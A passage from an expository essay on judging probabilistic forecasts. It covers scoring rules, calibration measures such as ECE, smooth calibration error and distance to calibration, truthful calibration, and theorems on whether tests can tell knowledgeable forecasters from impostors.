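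They also simulated thousands of years of elections from FiveThirtyEight's 2020 model, treating it as the truth. It took 84 years to distinguish that model from *The Economist*'s forecast by the Brier score on state results, and 1,208 years by squared error in the national electoral vote. The real wait would probably be longer, because the simulation assumed that polls, parties and voters never change.

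Andrew Gelman, a statistician who worked on *The Economist*'s forecast, replied in *Why are we making probabilistic election forecasts?* (2024) that Grimmer and colleagues discard too much information by recording only who won. Forecasters also predict the margin of victory, and nobody who knew the economic conditions and the polls in 1984 would have called Ronald Reagan's landslide a coin toss. Elliott Morris of FiveThirtyEight added that someone tossing a coin doesn't even know that Wyoming reliably votes Republican. Grimmer and colleagues answered that it would take until 2028, on average, to distinguish a forecaster who began in 1980 and was right 85% of the time from a pundit who tossed a coin.

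A simple calculation partly supports Gelman. Suppose two forecasters both predict a two-point lead, with errors that follow a bell curve. One assumes a standard deviation of two points, which implies an 84% chance of winning, and the other assumes four points, which implies 69%. If the first is right, it takes about 95 elections to separate them by two standard deviations using wins and losses. Using log loss on the margins, it takes about eleven elections, which is still 44 years.

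Gelman agrees that election results can discredit a very bad forecast, such as the 99% chance of winning that some models gave Hillary Clinton in 2016, but that they can't show which of several reasonable forecasts is best. There are too few elections, and both the models and the conditions change from one to the next. We can't even show that one of these predictors has a lower expected loss than another.

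### The case for low loss

Low loss is still a good candidate for the right standard. Given enough comparable cases, predictors closer to p\* get lower loss. *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* points out that a strictly proper rule doesn't require anyone to believe that a true distribution exists. The q in the proof can be a forecaster's personal degree of belief, and reporting it honestly still minimizes the loss they expect. Anyone can calculate the loss from just a forecast and an outcome.

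The same rules can also train a predictor. *Strictly proper scoring rules for node selection tasks on graphs* (2026) explains that lowering the average loss on past cases pushes a model's probabilities towards those of the data. Propriety matters even though a program has no private opinion to hide, because training with absolute error, which is not proper, would push its forecasts towards 0 and 1 even when the outcomes were uncertain.

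Murphy (1993), in *What is a good forecast?*, separates three things people mean by a good forecast. Consistency is agreement between the forecast and the forecaster's own judgement. Quality is agreement between the forecasts and what happens. Value is the benefit to people who use the forecasts. A proper loss measures quality and gives forecasters a reason to be consistent. This incentive matters because outsiders can rarely check consistency directly. Brooks and Doswell (1996), for instance, could not assess it in the forecasts they studied.

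If critics object that a low-loss forecast can be useless, defenders of low loss can use Murphy's distinction between quality and value to reply that correctness is a matter of quality and usefulness is a separate question. *Forecast verification*, a guide by meteorologists, gives the example of predicting clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season, which has high quality and almost no value. Conversely, a model that predicts scattered thunderstorms in the right region but the wrong spots does badly on most measures, yet may be very useful to a forecaster writing a public bulletin.

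However, Murphy didn't think a single number could capture quality. The guide lists nine aspects of quality that he distinguished, including bias, accuracy and the ability to separate one kind of case from another. He also reported that better quality may not always bring more value if people measure quality too narrowly.

A low loss isn't always a sign of good reasoning either. A comment on the online essay *What is a "Good" Prediction?* gives the example of an election that candidate A has about an 80% chance of winning. Naive people say 50%. Smart people notice that A will do better in the debates and say 60%. Very smart people realise that the other candidate's poor performance will win sympathy, and say 30%. Only extremely smart people also foresee an economic crash that will help A, and say 80%. The very smart have the highest expected loss, although they understand more than the naive.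 This can happen in one election, but over many elections with similar features, people who know more will have an average loss at least as low as those who know less, provided everyone states the correct probability given what they know.

Gopalan and Hu raise a more practical problem. If the predictor with the lowest loss gives a 60% chance of rain, it isn't clear what the user should conclude. Suppose the only choices are a predictor that gives 50% every day and one that gives 60% on half the days, when it rains 90% of the time, and 40% on the other half, when it rains 10% of the time. The second has the lower squared loss, 0.18 against 0.25, and is the better choice under any proper loss. But on the days it predicts 60%, a farmer who plans for rain on six days in ten will get rain on nine.

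## Is a calibrated predictor correct?

The forecaster can fix the farmer's problem by announcing 90% and 10% instead of 60% and 40%. The days stay in the same two groups, the average squared loss falls from 0.18 to 0.09, and the farmer can take the new numbers at face value. Gopalan and Hu call this step recalibration.

A predictor is perfectly calibrated if, for every value v that it uses,

E[y | p(x) = v] = v.

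When a predictor is calibrated, the event happens in 60% of the cases where the forecast is 60%, and likewise for other forecasts. If many cases share each forecast, anyone can check this from outcomes, without knowing p\*. Calibration also makes forecasts easy to use, because someone who has only the forecast to go on can do no better than to act as if it were the true probability.

### Ten days of rain

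Suppose the following ten days are the whole population, and three forecasters each give a probability of rain for every day. The first always gives the overall frequency of rain, the second looks only at a barometer, and the third knows the weather in advance.

| Days | Air pressure | Weather | Constant | Barometer | Perfect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 3, 4 | low | wet | 30% | 60% | 100% |
| 2, 5 | low | dry | 30% | 60% | 0% |
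| 6 to 10 | high | dry | 30% | 0% | 0% |

All three predictors are perfectly calibrated. It rains on three of the ten days with a 30% forecast, on three of the five days with a 60% forecast, and on none of the days with a 0% forecast. Yet their average squared losses are 0.21, 0.12 and 0.

Suppose it rains on three of ten days, and all three are among the five days with low pressure. For a low-pressure day, one calibrated forecaster can give a 30% chance of rain and another 60%. The forecasts don't contradict each other, because 30% is the share of wet days among all ten and 60% is the share among the five with low pressure. Calibration therefore doesn't solve the reference class problem. Each predictor has its own reference classes, which are the groups of cases to which it gives the same number, and calibration only requires that number to match the frequency of rain in the group.

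The classes don't have to make sense, either. As Qiao (2026) points out in *Computational and Statistical Hardness of Calibration Distance*, forecasting each class's own frequency is calibrated however we divide the cases. Ten days can be divided into classes in 115,975 ways, although some of them lead to the same forecasts.

The true probabilities p\* are always calibrated, but so is forecasting the overall average for everyone. In world A, where a secret rule determines who falls ill, a forecast of 1/2 for everyone is perfectly calibrated and wrong by 1/2 about every person. The worse of two predictors can even be better calibrated. On the farmer's two groups of days, a forecaster who says 95% and 5% is slightly miscalibrated and has a squared loss of 0.0925, while one who says 50% every day is perfectly calibrated and has a squared loss of 0.25.

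Few people who work on calibration would call it sufficient for correctness. Collina, Globus-Harris and Roth (2026), in *Calibration, Decisions, and Collaboration in Learning*, call it a minimal desirable property, and Gopalan and Hu want it alongside others, such as low loss. Calibration also constrains only the average over everyone with the same forecast, so it can hide errors in opposite directions for different groups of patients. A predictor that isn't calibrated can't equal p\*, so calibration could still be a necessary condition for correctness. But no real predictor is exactly calibrated, and approximate calibration is surprisingly hard to define.

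### Expected calibration error

The most common measure is the expected calibration error (ECE),

ECE(p) = E | E[y | p(x)] − p(x) |,

which is the average gap between a forecast and the frequency of the event among cases with that forecast. The farmer's original forecasts were all off by 0.3, so their ECE was 0.3.

Gopalan and Hu use a tiny example to show what is wrong with this measure. There are two equally common kinds of case, a and b. The outcome is always 0 for a and always 1 for b. A predictor that gives both a probability of 1/2 has an ECE of 0. Now lower the forecast for a to 1/2 − ε and raise the forecast for b to 1/2 + ε, where ε is very small. The two kinds of case no longer share a forecast, so we have to compare each forecast with its own frequency:

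| Case | Forecast | Frequency | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1/2 − ε | 0 | 1/2 − ε |
| b | 1/2 + ε | 1 | 1/2 − ε |

The ECE jumped from 0 to 1/2 − ε. If ε is 0.001, the ECE is now 0.499, although no forecast moved by more than 0.1 percentage points. Both forecasts moved towards the true probabilities, and the squared loss fell slightly.

This matters in practice because neural networks rarely give two people exactly the same forecast. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2022), in *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration*, warn that ECE is likely to greatly overstate the miscalibration of such a predictor. ECE is also hard to estimate, because if every forecast in a sample is different, each observed frequency comes from a single case and is 0 or 1. Unique features cause the same difficulty for p\*.

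The usual remedy is to divide the range from 0 to 1 into bins of equal width and compare the average forecast in each bin with the frequency there. With two bins, the forecasts 0.499 and 0.501 fall on opposite sides of the boundary at 0.5, and the binned error is 0.499. With three bins, both fall into the middle one, where the average forecast is 0.5 and half the outcomes are 1, so the binned error is 0. Ten bins give the same error as two, and eleven the same as three, because only an even number of bins puts a boundary at 0.5.

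*Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compares versions of an image classifier trained on different amounts of data. Under a standard binned calibration error, the relationship between calibration and predictive quality reversed when the number of bins increased from 5 to 2,000. A claim that one model is better calibrated than another may therefore depend on the number of bins, which is not a property of either model.

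### Smooth calibration error and distance to calibration

We can also think of ECE as the result of an audit. The auditor chooses a weight w(v) between −1 and 1 for each forecast value v and calculates

E[ w(p(x)) (y − p(x)) ].

The auditor gets the highest possible result, which is the ECE, by giving a weight of 1 to forecasts that are too low and −1 to forecasts that are too high. In the two-case example, the weight switches from −1 at 0.499 to 1 at 0.501.

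Smooth calibration error, which Sham Kakade and Dean Foster introduced in 2008, doesn't allow such sudden switches. Two weights can differ by no more than their forecasts do, so the weights for 0.499 and 0.501 differ by at most 0.002. With weights this close, the errors for a and b, −0.499 and 0.499, almost cancel, and the smooth calibration error is about 0.0005.

This fixes both faults of ECE. If the forecasts change by δ on average, the smooth error changes by at most 2δ. The sample size needed to estimate it depends on the desired precision, not on how many different forecasts the predictor makes.

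However, people can't always act on smoothly calibrated forecasts as they stand. If the two forecasts are swapped, the event that never happens has a forecast of 0.501 and the event that always happens has 0.499. The smooth error is still about 0.0005, but someone who prepares for whichever outcome is forecast as more likely will be wrong every time. *The Importance of Being Smoothly Calibrated* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2026) discusses a remedy, which is to add random noise to each forecast before acting on it. In this example the user would then be right about half the time, as with a constant forecast of 1/2.

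By 2022 there were so many measures that Błasiok and colleagues asked what they were all supposed to be measuring. Their answer was the distance to calibration, the smallest average change that would make the predictor perfectly calibrated:

dCE(p) = min E | p(x) − q(x) |, over all perfectly calibrated predictors q.

The two-case example has only two calibrated predictors. One gives 1/2 to both cases, and the other gives 0 to a and 1 to b. The example's predictor is closer to the first, so its distance to calibration is ε. This fits the intuition that the predictor is almost calibrated.

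Unfortunately, forecasts and outcomes alone do not determine this distance. Suppose a predictor gives half of all cases 0.375 and the other half 0.625, and the event happens in exactly half of each group. In one population, every case has a true probability of 1/2. Every calibrated predictor must then give 1/2 to everyone, and the distance is 0.125. But the population could also look like this, in an example adapted from Gopalan and Hu:

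| Share of cases | True probability | Forecast | Calibrated alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| 10% | 1 | 0.375 | 0.5 |
| 10% | 0 | 0.625 | 0.5 |
| 40% | 0.625 | 0.625 | 0.625 |

Here, changing a fifth of the forecasts by 0.125 is enough, so the distance is at most 0.025. Someone who sees only forecasts and outcomes can't tell which population they are looking at. In general, a distance of η can look the same as one of 2η², so 0.01 can look like 0.0002. Smooth calibration error is always within a factor of two of the smallest distance that fits the data, which is about as good as this limit allows.

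Qiao proved that computing the exact distance from a predictor to the nearest calibrated one is NP-hard, even with a complete description of the population, including the features and their true probabilities. A fast general method would therefore also solve many problems that have no known fast solution. Given that description, a nearby calibrated predictor proves that the distance is small, much as a cut of equal capacity proves that a flow is maximum, but proving that the distance is large is hard in general. Qiao also writes that there is still no consensus on the right measure of miscalibration.

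### Four requirements

Gopalan and Hu list four things that one might want from a notion of approximate calibration:

1. It should approximately preserve what makes perfect calibration useful, including simple decision making.
2. It should be efficient to measure from samples of forecasts and outcomes.
3. Tiny changes to the forecasts should not change it much.
4. It should extend beyond yes/no events to outcomes with many possible values, while remaining efficient.

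They found in 2025 that no single notion met all four. ECE meets only the first, and smooth calibration error meets the first three.

The fourth is difficult because the number of possible forecasts grows rapidly with the number of values the outcome can take. If forecasters round to the nearest tenth, a yes/no event has 11 possible forecasts, and an outcome with ten possible values has 92,378. An outcome with a hundred has about 43 trillion, so hardly any two cases will share a forecast. According to *Sample-efficient Multiclass Calibration under ℓp Error* (2025), under one natural definition of distance, even testing whether a predictor is perfectly calibrated takes a sample that grows exponentially with the number of possible values.

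The first two requirements also conflict if we read the first one strictly. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues, 2026) considers a perfectly calibrated predictor whose forecasts are spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3. In any finite sample all the forecasts are different, so with hindsight a user could have replaced each one with its outcome and reduced the squared loss by at least 1/9. A measure that bounds every such loss is therefore at least 1/9 on a sample of any size. So no measure can both approach zero on growing samples from calibrated predictors and guarantee that people who follow the forecasts exactly lose little.

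One solution is to ask users to round forecasts before acting on them. A new measure, soft-binned calibration decision loss (SCDL), first rounds each forecast at random to a neighbouring point on a grid. On a grid of quarters, a forecast of 0.3 becomes 0.25 with probability 80% and 0.5 with probability 20%, which keeps the average at 0.3. These probabilities change gradually with the forecast, so there is no sudden jump like the one between two bins. The measure then calculates how much users could lose by trusting the rounded forecasts. The grid is chosen so that this loss and the rounding error are about the same size. Users who round in the same way lose at most four times the SCDL.

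| Measure | Decisions | Estimation | Small changes | Many possible values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | reliable | hard | can cause jumps | inefficient |
| Smooth error | reliable after adding noise | easy | harmless | inefficient |
| SCDL | reliable after rounding | easy | harmless | not defined |

SCDL is an improvement for yes/no events. It needs a smaller sample than binned ECE for the same precision, and it guards against every way of reinterpreting the forecasts, while some earlier measures covered only systematic shifts up or down. But it is defined only for yes/no events, so it doesn't overturn the survey's finding.

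### Misreporting to look calibrated

Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues (2024) showed in *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* that honest forecasts often don't earn the best calibration score, even when the forecaster knows p\*. In their example, days come in blocks of three. The first is equally likely to be wet or dry, the second is always dry and the third is always wet.

| Day | Honest forecast | Strategic forecast if day 1 was wet | Strategic forecast if day 1 was dry |
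|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (coin toss) | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 2 (dry) | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 3 (wet) | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |

Over 100 blocks, the honest forecaster says 1/2 a hundred times. The number of wet days among those typically differs from 50 by about four, which gives an ECE of about 0.013. For each coin toss, the strategic forecaster also says 1/2 on a day it knows will have the opposite weather, so exactly half of its 1/2 forecasts fall on wet days. Its ECE is zero, but its squared loss is twice the honest forecaster's.

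A forecaster can lower their measured calibration error by misreporting, even without seeing earlier outcomes. In *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025) consider people whose true probabilities are all different, lie between 1/3 and 2/3, and average 50%. A doctor who reports these probabilities has an expected calibration error (ECE) of at least 1/3 on any sample, because each forecast occurs once and differs from its outcome, 0 or 1, by at least 1/3. A doctor who says 50% to everyone has an ECE close to zero on a large sample. Binning reduces the gap but doesn't remove it. For all the calibration measures they knew of, including smooth calibration error, replacing every forecast with the average forecast never increases the measured error. A hospital that rewarded doctors for their measured calibration would give them a reason to withhold what they know about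 individual patients.

Proper scoring rules reward honesty, but they don't measure calibration. In world B, where everyone's true probability is 1/2, a perfect forecaster has a squared loss of 0.25 however large the sample. A calibration measure should approach zero for a calibrated predictor (completeness) and stay above zero for a miscalibrated one (soundness).

Hartline and colleagues found a measure that is complete, sound and exactly truthful when the forecaster makes all the forecasts before seeing any outcomes. It splits the forecasts into two bins at a random threshold. In each bin it adds up the differences between forecasts and outcomes and squares the total. It then adds the two squares, divides by T², where T is the number of cases, and averages over all thresholds. If the outcomes are independent, the expected result is

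the same measure with true probabilities in place of outcomes + (1/T²) × the sum of p\*(1 − p\*) over all cases.

The first term is zero for honest forecasts. The second comes from chance and doesn't depend on the forecasts, like the variance term in squared loss. In world B it is 0.25/T, or 0.0025 with 100 cases. An ordinary binned error divides by the number of cases in each bin, so a forecaster can reduce the effect of chance by putting everyone into one large bin. Using one large bin doesn't help here, because the variances of independent outcomes add up to the same total however we group them. Always stating the overall frequency still gets a score that approaches zero, as it must under any complete measure, but it no longer scores better than honest forecasts.

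*Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (Gokul, Hu and colleagues, 2026) proves that no complete and sound calibration measure can be exactly truthful when the forecaster sees each outcome before making the next forecast. The reason is easiest to see for a measure that ignores the order of the days. Suppose that ten days with a 50% chance of rain are followed by ten days of certain rain. About one time in a thousand, the first ten days are all dry. An honest forecaster then says 100% on each of the remaining days, and the record shows ten forecasts of 50% without rain. If the forecaster keeps saying 50% instead, the record shows twenty such forecasts and ten wet days, which looks perfectly calibrated. With long enough periods, any complete and sound measure that ignores order will give the second record a better score.

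Such runs of bad luck are rare, so the incentive to misreport can be very small. Haghtalab and colleagues had already built a measure that applies smooth calibration error to a random selection of the days. Forecasters can't tell which past imbalances will count, so they gain little by correcting them. An honest forecaster's expected error is therefore within a constant factor of the lowest possible. Gokul and colleagues constructed measures for which that factor approaches 1 almost exponentially fast as the number of forecasts grows.

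## Can a test tell a knowledgeable forecaster from an ignorant one?

The forecasters who gained by misreporting knew the true probabilities. A more serious worry is a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather but wants to pass for an expert.

Suppose a forecaster announces a probability of rain every morning, and after a set number of days a test passes or fails the record of forecasts and outcomes. Roth (2021), in *Calibrated Prediction*, imagines an "oracular weatherman" who learns each day's true probability and announces it. A useful test should nearly always pass the weatherman and should fail someone who only pretends to know the probabilities.

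A test that only requires the average forecast to match the overall frequency of rain is too weak, because a forecaster can pass it by saying 100% after every wet day and 0% after every dry one. Each forecast repeats the previous day's outcome, so over T days the average forecast and the frequency of rain differ by at most 1/T. This forecaster fails a calibration test in changeable weather, because many of the days with a forecast of 100% stay dry.

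Both tests use only the announced forecasts and what happened next. Dawid (1984), in *Present Position and Potential Developments*, proposed an approach to statistics based on such records. He called it prequential, a blend of "predictive" and "sequential", as he explains in *Prequential Analysis*. Under his prequential principle, a verdict on a forecaster should depend only on the forecasts actually made and the outcomes that followed. Two forecasters whose forecasts match every day must therefore get the same verdict, even if they would have disagreed in different weather. This suits ordinary practice, since a weather service publishes its forecast for tomorrow but not what it would have forecast after a different week.

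### Becoming calibrated without knowing anything

An opponent who controls the weather can ruin the calibration of any fixed forecasting rule by making it rain exactly when the forecast is below 1/2. But Foster and Vohra proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998) that a forecaster who partly randomizes the forecasts can become calibrated on every sequence of outcomes. The opponent may know the forecaster's method and the whole record so far, but not the forecaster's latest random choice, as Gupta and Ramdas explain in *Faster online calibration without randomization* (2022).

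Here is a simple method, based on Roth's lecture. The forecaster divides the forecasts into ten groups, from 0–10% to 90–100%, and keeps a balance for each group, which is the sum of y − p over the days with a forecast in that group. A positive balance means that it rained more often than the forecasts implied. To stay calibrated, the forecaster has to keep the balances small, so we follow the sum of their squares. On a day with forecast p in a group with balance V, this sum changes by

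2V(y − p) + (y − p)².

The second term is never more than 1, so the forecaster needs to control the first. Suppose the balance is +3 for the 30–40% group and −3 for the 40–50% group. The forecaster tosses a coin and says either 39.9% or 40.1%.

| Forecast | First term if it rains | First term if it stays dry |
|---|---|---|
| 39.9% | +3.606 | −2.394 |
| 40.1% | −3.594 | +2.406 |
| Average over the coin toss | +0.006 | +0.006 |

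An opponent who saw the coin land before choosing the weather could add at least 2.4 every day. Without seeing it, the opponent can expect to add only 0.006, and even less if the two forecasts are closer together. If the two balances differ in size, the forecaster uses a biased coin that favours the group with the smaller balance.

The forecaster always has a safe choice. If the lowest group's balance is negative, a forecast of 0% can't make the first term positive, and neither can a forecast of 100% if the highest group's balance is positive. Any forecast in a group with a balance of zero is also safe. In the remaining case, the lowest group's balance is positive and the highest group's is negative, so some group with a positive balance is directly below one with a negative balance, as in the table.

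The sum of squares therefore grows by little more than 1 a day on average. After T days, a forecaster who has never looked at a barometer has an expected calibration error over the ten groups of at most about √(10/T). That is 3 percentage points after 10,000 days and 0.3 after a million.

A tester could respond with stricter checks. *Calibration*, a survey by Foster and Vohra (2011), gives the example of weather that repeats the pattern dry, dry, wet, wet. A forecast of 50% every day is calibrated overall, and also on the odd days and on the even days. The forecast fails on days that follow two dry days, when it always rains. But Sandroni, Smorodinsky and Vohra proved in 2003 that a randomising forecaster can satisfy any countable list of such checks on every sequence. The list can include every check that a computer program could carry out.

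### Sandroni's theorem

Sandroni (2003), in *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*, extended the result far beyond calibration. A law, in what follows, is an assignment of probabilities to all possible sequences of weather. The theorem covers any test that reaches a verdict after a fixed number of days and passes the truth with probability 1 − ε, which means that

Pr[ a forecaster who announces the true probabilities passes ] ≥ 1 − ε for every law.

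For every such test, there is a randomised strategy that needs no knowledge of the weather and for which

Pr[ the forecaster passes ] ≥ 1 − ε on every sequence of outcomes.

The first probability comes from the weather, and the second comes entirely from the forecaster's own random choices.

The proof uses the minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928. Suppose two players each show one side of a coin, and you win if the sides match. If your opponent has to tell you first how they will choose, you can win at least half the time. For example, if they plan to show heads with probability 70%, you show heads. The minimax theorem implies that you can guarantee the same chance of winning when you have to reveal your plan first, as long as you may randomise. In this game, you can do that by tossing your coin.

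Now let the opponent choose the weather and the forecaster choose a forecasting strategy. The forecaster wins by passing the test.

1. Suppose the opponent has to reveal their plan first. The plan may involve chance, so it is a law for the weather.
2. The forecaster can work out each day's probability from this law and announce it. These are the true probabilities, so the forecaster passes with probability at least 1 − ε.
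3. By the minimax theorem, the forecaster can guarantee the same probability of passing when the opponent doesn't reveal anything. A single randomised strategy must therefore work against every plan.
4. One possible plan is to pick a particular sequence and stick to it, so the strategy works on every sequence.

The forecaster who knows the law appears only in the argument, so nobody actually has to reveal a law. The argument proves that a strategy exists without showing how to calculate it.

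The theorem requires the test to be finite. Forecasters can announce infinitely many different numbers, so the proof needs Ky Fan's 1953 version of the minimax theorem, which requires a kind of continuity. *A prequential test for exchangeable theories* (2013) shows in a compact version of the proof that the test's finiteness guarantees this continuity. The test must also pass the truth under every law. The forecaster must know the test, be able to randomise and have unlimited computing power. Keeping the test secret doesn't help much, according to Foster and Vohra, because the forecaster can treat a secret test as a random mixture of known ones, and a mixture of tests that pass the truth also passes the truth.

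*Testable forecasts* (Pomatto, 2021) gives an example of a test that an ignorant forecaster can easily pass. Forecasters pass if they gave the actual weather a higher probability than a benchmark did. Suppose the benchmark is a fair coin and the test lasts ten days, so the benchmark gives each of the 1,024 possible sequences a probability of 1/1,024. An ignorant forecaster picks one sequence at random, gives it a probability of zero and gives each of the others 1/1,023. This forecaster fails only if the chosen sequence occurs, so they have a 99.9% chance of passing, whatever the weather. The test can also fail an expert who knows the true probabilities. If the weather really does follow a fair coin, an honest expert always fails because their forecast is the same as the benchmark.

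Olszewski and Sandroni (2009), in *A nonmanipulable test*, use a contract to show the practical consequence. Suppose a client pays €100 for forecasts and charges a €1,000 penalty if they fail a test that an expert who knows the true probabilities passes 95% of the time. The expert can expect to earn €100 − 0.05 × €1,000 = €50. An ignorant forecaster using Sandroni's strategy can expect to earn at least as much, so the contract doesn't deter impostors.

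The client could instead use a proper scoring rule, such as the Brier score. Foster and Hart, in *Calibeating*, recommend judging expertise by this score, because anyone can make their calibration error small. It works for comparing forecasters, but to set a pass mark for a single forecaster, the tester would have to know in advance how unpredictable the weather is. Foster and Vohra make this objection to tests based on log loss.

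### Asking for a complete law

In *A Category Test that Cannot be Manipulated*, Dekel and Feinberg (2005) require the forecaster to announce a complete probability law for an endless sequence of weather before the first day, instead of a number each day. They proved that some tests of such laws pass a forecaster who announces the true law, but fail every randomised strategy on some sequences. Their proof assumes the continuum hypothesis, a statement about infinite sets that the usual axioms of mathematics neither prove nor refute. Olszewski and Sandroni later constructed such a test explicitly, without that assumption.

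A simplified version of their test uses the event that the first t days are dry and it rains on some later day. Under any law, the probability of this event approaches zero as t grows. The tester finds the smallest t for which the announced law gives the event a probability of at most 5%, and fails the forecaster if the event happens. Someone who announces the true law fails at most 5% of the time.

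| Announced chance of rain, the same every day | Smallest t |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |

A forecaster who picks one of these laws at random is certain to fail if rain follows 299 dry days. However the forecaster randomizes among the laws, a long enough drought will exceed the announced law's t with probability as close to 1 as we like. If rain follows that drought, the forecaster almost certainly fails. Sandroni's theorem doesn't apply because the test has no deadline. The tester can't pass the forecaster while a drought lasts.

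This protection is weak. An ignorant forecaster fails only after a drought that may be extremely unlikely, and Olszewski and Sandroni do not claim that such a forecaster will probably fail their test. They add that for any test that passes a forecaster who knows the true law, and any finite list of laws, an ignorant forecaster has a strategy that will probably pass if one of the listed laws is true.

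The test also violates the prequential principle. Suppose Ann's law gives a 50% chance of rain every day. Bob's law is the same except that if the first six days are all dry, it will never rain. Then t is 5 for Ann but 4 for Bob, because his law gives a probability of only 3/64, or 4.7%, to four dry days with rain later. If the first four days are dry and it rains on the fifth, Bob fails and Ann doesn't, although both forecast 50% every day and their laws differ only in what happens after six dry days at the start, which didn't occur.

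Shmaya (2008), in *Many inspections are manipulable*, proved that this violation of the prequential principle is hard to avoid. Even an infinitely long record doesn't help if the forecaster announces only a probability for each coming day. The result covers every Borel test, including all tests built from conditions on finite records by taking limits. Using the axiom of choice, Shmaya also proved that some other tests can't be cheated, but nobody could carry them out. In practice, a tester who faces a single forecaster and assumes nothing about the weather or the forecaster's computing power has to choose between following the prequential principle and using a test that impostors can't be sure to pass.

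### Limits on computing power

Sandroni's strategy may take an enormous amount of computation. In *The Complexity of Forecast Testing*, Fortnow and Vohra (2009) found a test that runs quickly, but an ignorant forecaster must solve very hard problems to be sure of passing it.

One test reads the early outcomes as a large number in binary and checks whether the later ones give its prime factors. The forecaster fails if they do and the forecast made after seeing the number gave those later outcomes a probability below ε. Otherwise the forecaster passes. A forecaster who announces the true probabilities fails only if the factors appear when their probability was below ε, so the chance of failing is less than ε.

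An ignorant forecaster has to be ready for any number, followed by its prime factors. To pass the test, they must give the correct factors a probability of at least ε after seeing the number. But then anyone could factor numbers by repeatedly drawing sequences at random from the forecast probabilities. With ε = 5%, the factors would turn up on average at least once in twenty draws. We can confirm them by checking that they are prime and multiplying them together.

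Factoring large numbers is assumed to be hard, but no one has proved it. Fortnow and Vohra therefore built a second test on PSPACE-hard problems, which computer scientists believe are even harder. A fast method for any of them would give a fast method for every problem that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time.

Both tests satisfy the prequential principle and give a result in finite time. But real weather records don't contain prime factors, so almost anyone would pass the factoring test on an ordinary record. Limiting the forecaster's computing power doesn't fix the calibration test either, since an ordinary computer can easily keep ten balances and toss a coin.

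### Two experts

Comparing two forecasters is more promising. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *Comparative Testing of Experts*, proved that if one of two experts knows the true law, a simple test can identify that expert in a fixed time, to any desired degree of reliability. The test essentially compares the probabilities that the two experts gave to the whole record, so it doesn't require knowing the law or having forecasts for weather that didn't happen.

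Suppose an expert correctly says 80% on half of all days and 20% on the other half, while an ignorant forecaster says 50% every day. After 30 days, the expert has typically given the observed outcomes about 300 times the probability that the ignorant forecaster did. An ignorant forecaster can get far ahead by luck, but only rarely. The probability any such forecaster gives the outcomes, divided by the probability the expert gives them, is at most 1 on average, so this ratio exceeds 20 at most one time in twenty.

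The second expert matters because it changes what the opponent in Sandroni's game can gain by choosing at random. Suppose that fair coin tosses have already determined a month's weather, as they did with illness in world A. A lone forecaster who says 50% every day will usually pass any test that passes the truth, since nobody can tell from the record that the tosses came first. But an expert who has seen the tosses can give each day's actual outcome a probability of 100%, and the other forecaster then falls behind by a factor of two each day, or 1,024 after ten days. Al-Najjar and Weinstein explain that with one forecaster, a random choice among laws is equivalent to a single law, which the forecaster could announce. This equivalence fails when someone else knows which law was chosen.

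*Testing Multiple Forecasters* (Feinberg and Stewart, 2008) uses cross-calibration, which checks each expert's calibration separately for every combination of the experts' forecasts. Suppose it rains on 80% of the days when one expert says 80% and the other says 50%. The second expert then fails. An expert who knows the true probabilities is sure to pass, whatever the others forecast.

These results assume that at least one of the experts knows the truth. Foster and Vohra report a theorem by Olszewski and Sandroni that if none of them does, they can each produce false forecasts that pass a comparative test whatever the weather. Feinberg and Stewart have a variant of their test that several impostors can't all pass at once, but it rejects some experts who do know the truth. A client choosing between two weather services may only need to know which is better, but that doesn't establish whether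 the better one's forecasts are correct.

### Assuming something about the weather

A tester can also stop requiring that a test pass the true forecast under every law. Suppose everyone agrees that the chance of rain is the same every day and independent of the past, and the forecaster only has to state that chance. The trick of excluding one sequence then no longer works, because the resulting law doesn't have this form.

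Pomatto shows that the best tests under such restrictions compare the forecaster with an imaginary Bayesian who starts out undecided between the permitted laws. Here the Bayesian could use Laplace's rule, which starts at 1/2 and moves towards the observed frequency. The forecaster passes if their number gives the record a higher probability than the Bayesian's forecasts do. If the real chance is 60% and the test lasts 10,000 days, the forecaster passes only if their number is within about 1.5 percentage points of the observed frequency. An expert who says 60% passes about 99.7% of the time, while someone who picks a number from 0 to 100% at random passes about 3% of the time.

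Pomatto also worked out exactly which restrictions make testing possible. The tester must be able to average the permitted laws into a law that is far from every one of them. Laplace's rule is such an average because its forecasts keep changing with the record, while the permitted laws' forecasts never do. If all laws are permitted, any average is permitted too, so the forecaster can announce it.

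The drawback is that the tester has to be right about the restriction. An expert who knows that winters are wetter than summers can't say so in this test. *Nonmanipulable Bayesian Testing* (Stewart, 2009) replaces the strict restriction with a prior, a set of weights on possible laws. Its test separates informed from uninformed experts with high probability according to the prior, but it rejects informed experts when the tester would soon have learned the true probabilities without them.

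### Impostors and sorting programs

The checker for a sorted list needs no second program, no limits on computing power and no assumptions about where the numbers came from. A program that puts ten different numbers in random order passes once in 3,628,800 attempts on average, and when it passes, its answer is correct. Any strategy that passes on every list is a way to sort. A forecaster, however, can pass a calibration test on every sequence without finding a single true probability, because the test compares the forecasts with outcomes, not with p\*.

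Whether this is a failure depends on the purpose of the test. Olszewski and Sandroni point out that Foster and Vohra's theorem is good news for someone who only wants calibrated forecasts, since it means they can have them whatever the outcomes turn out to be. Collina and colleagues also use the minimax argument constructively. They choose tests that true probabilities would pass and that matter to the forecasts' users, then build predictors that pass them. If users require only that a predictor pass those tests, one that does so on every sequence meets its specification as fully as a sorting program does.

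## Is it enough that no available test can tell the predictions from reality?

If a predictor only has to pass certain tests, we could make the list of tests as long as possible. Dwork and colleagues proposed a standard of this kind, which they call outcome indistinguishability. A predictor meets it if no test in a chosen class can distinguish the real world, where nature produces the outcomes, from a world where the predictor's numbers are the true probabilities. In that second world, which Collina and colleagues call Optimistica, it rains with probability 60% after a forecast of 60%.

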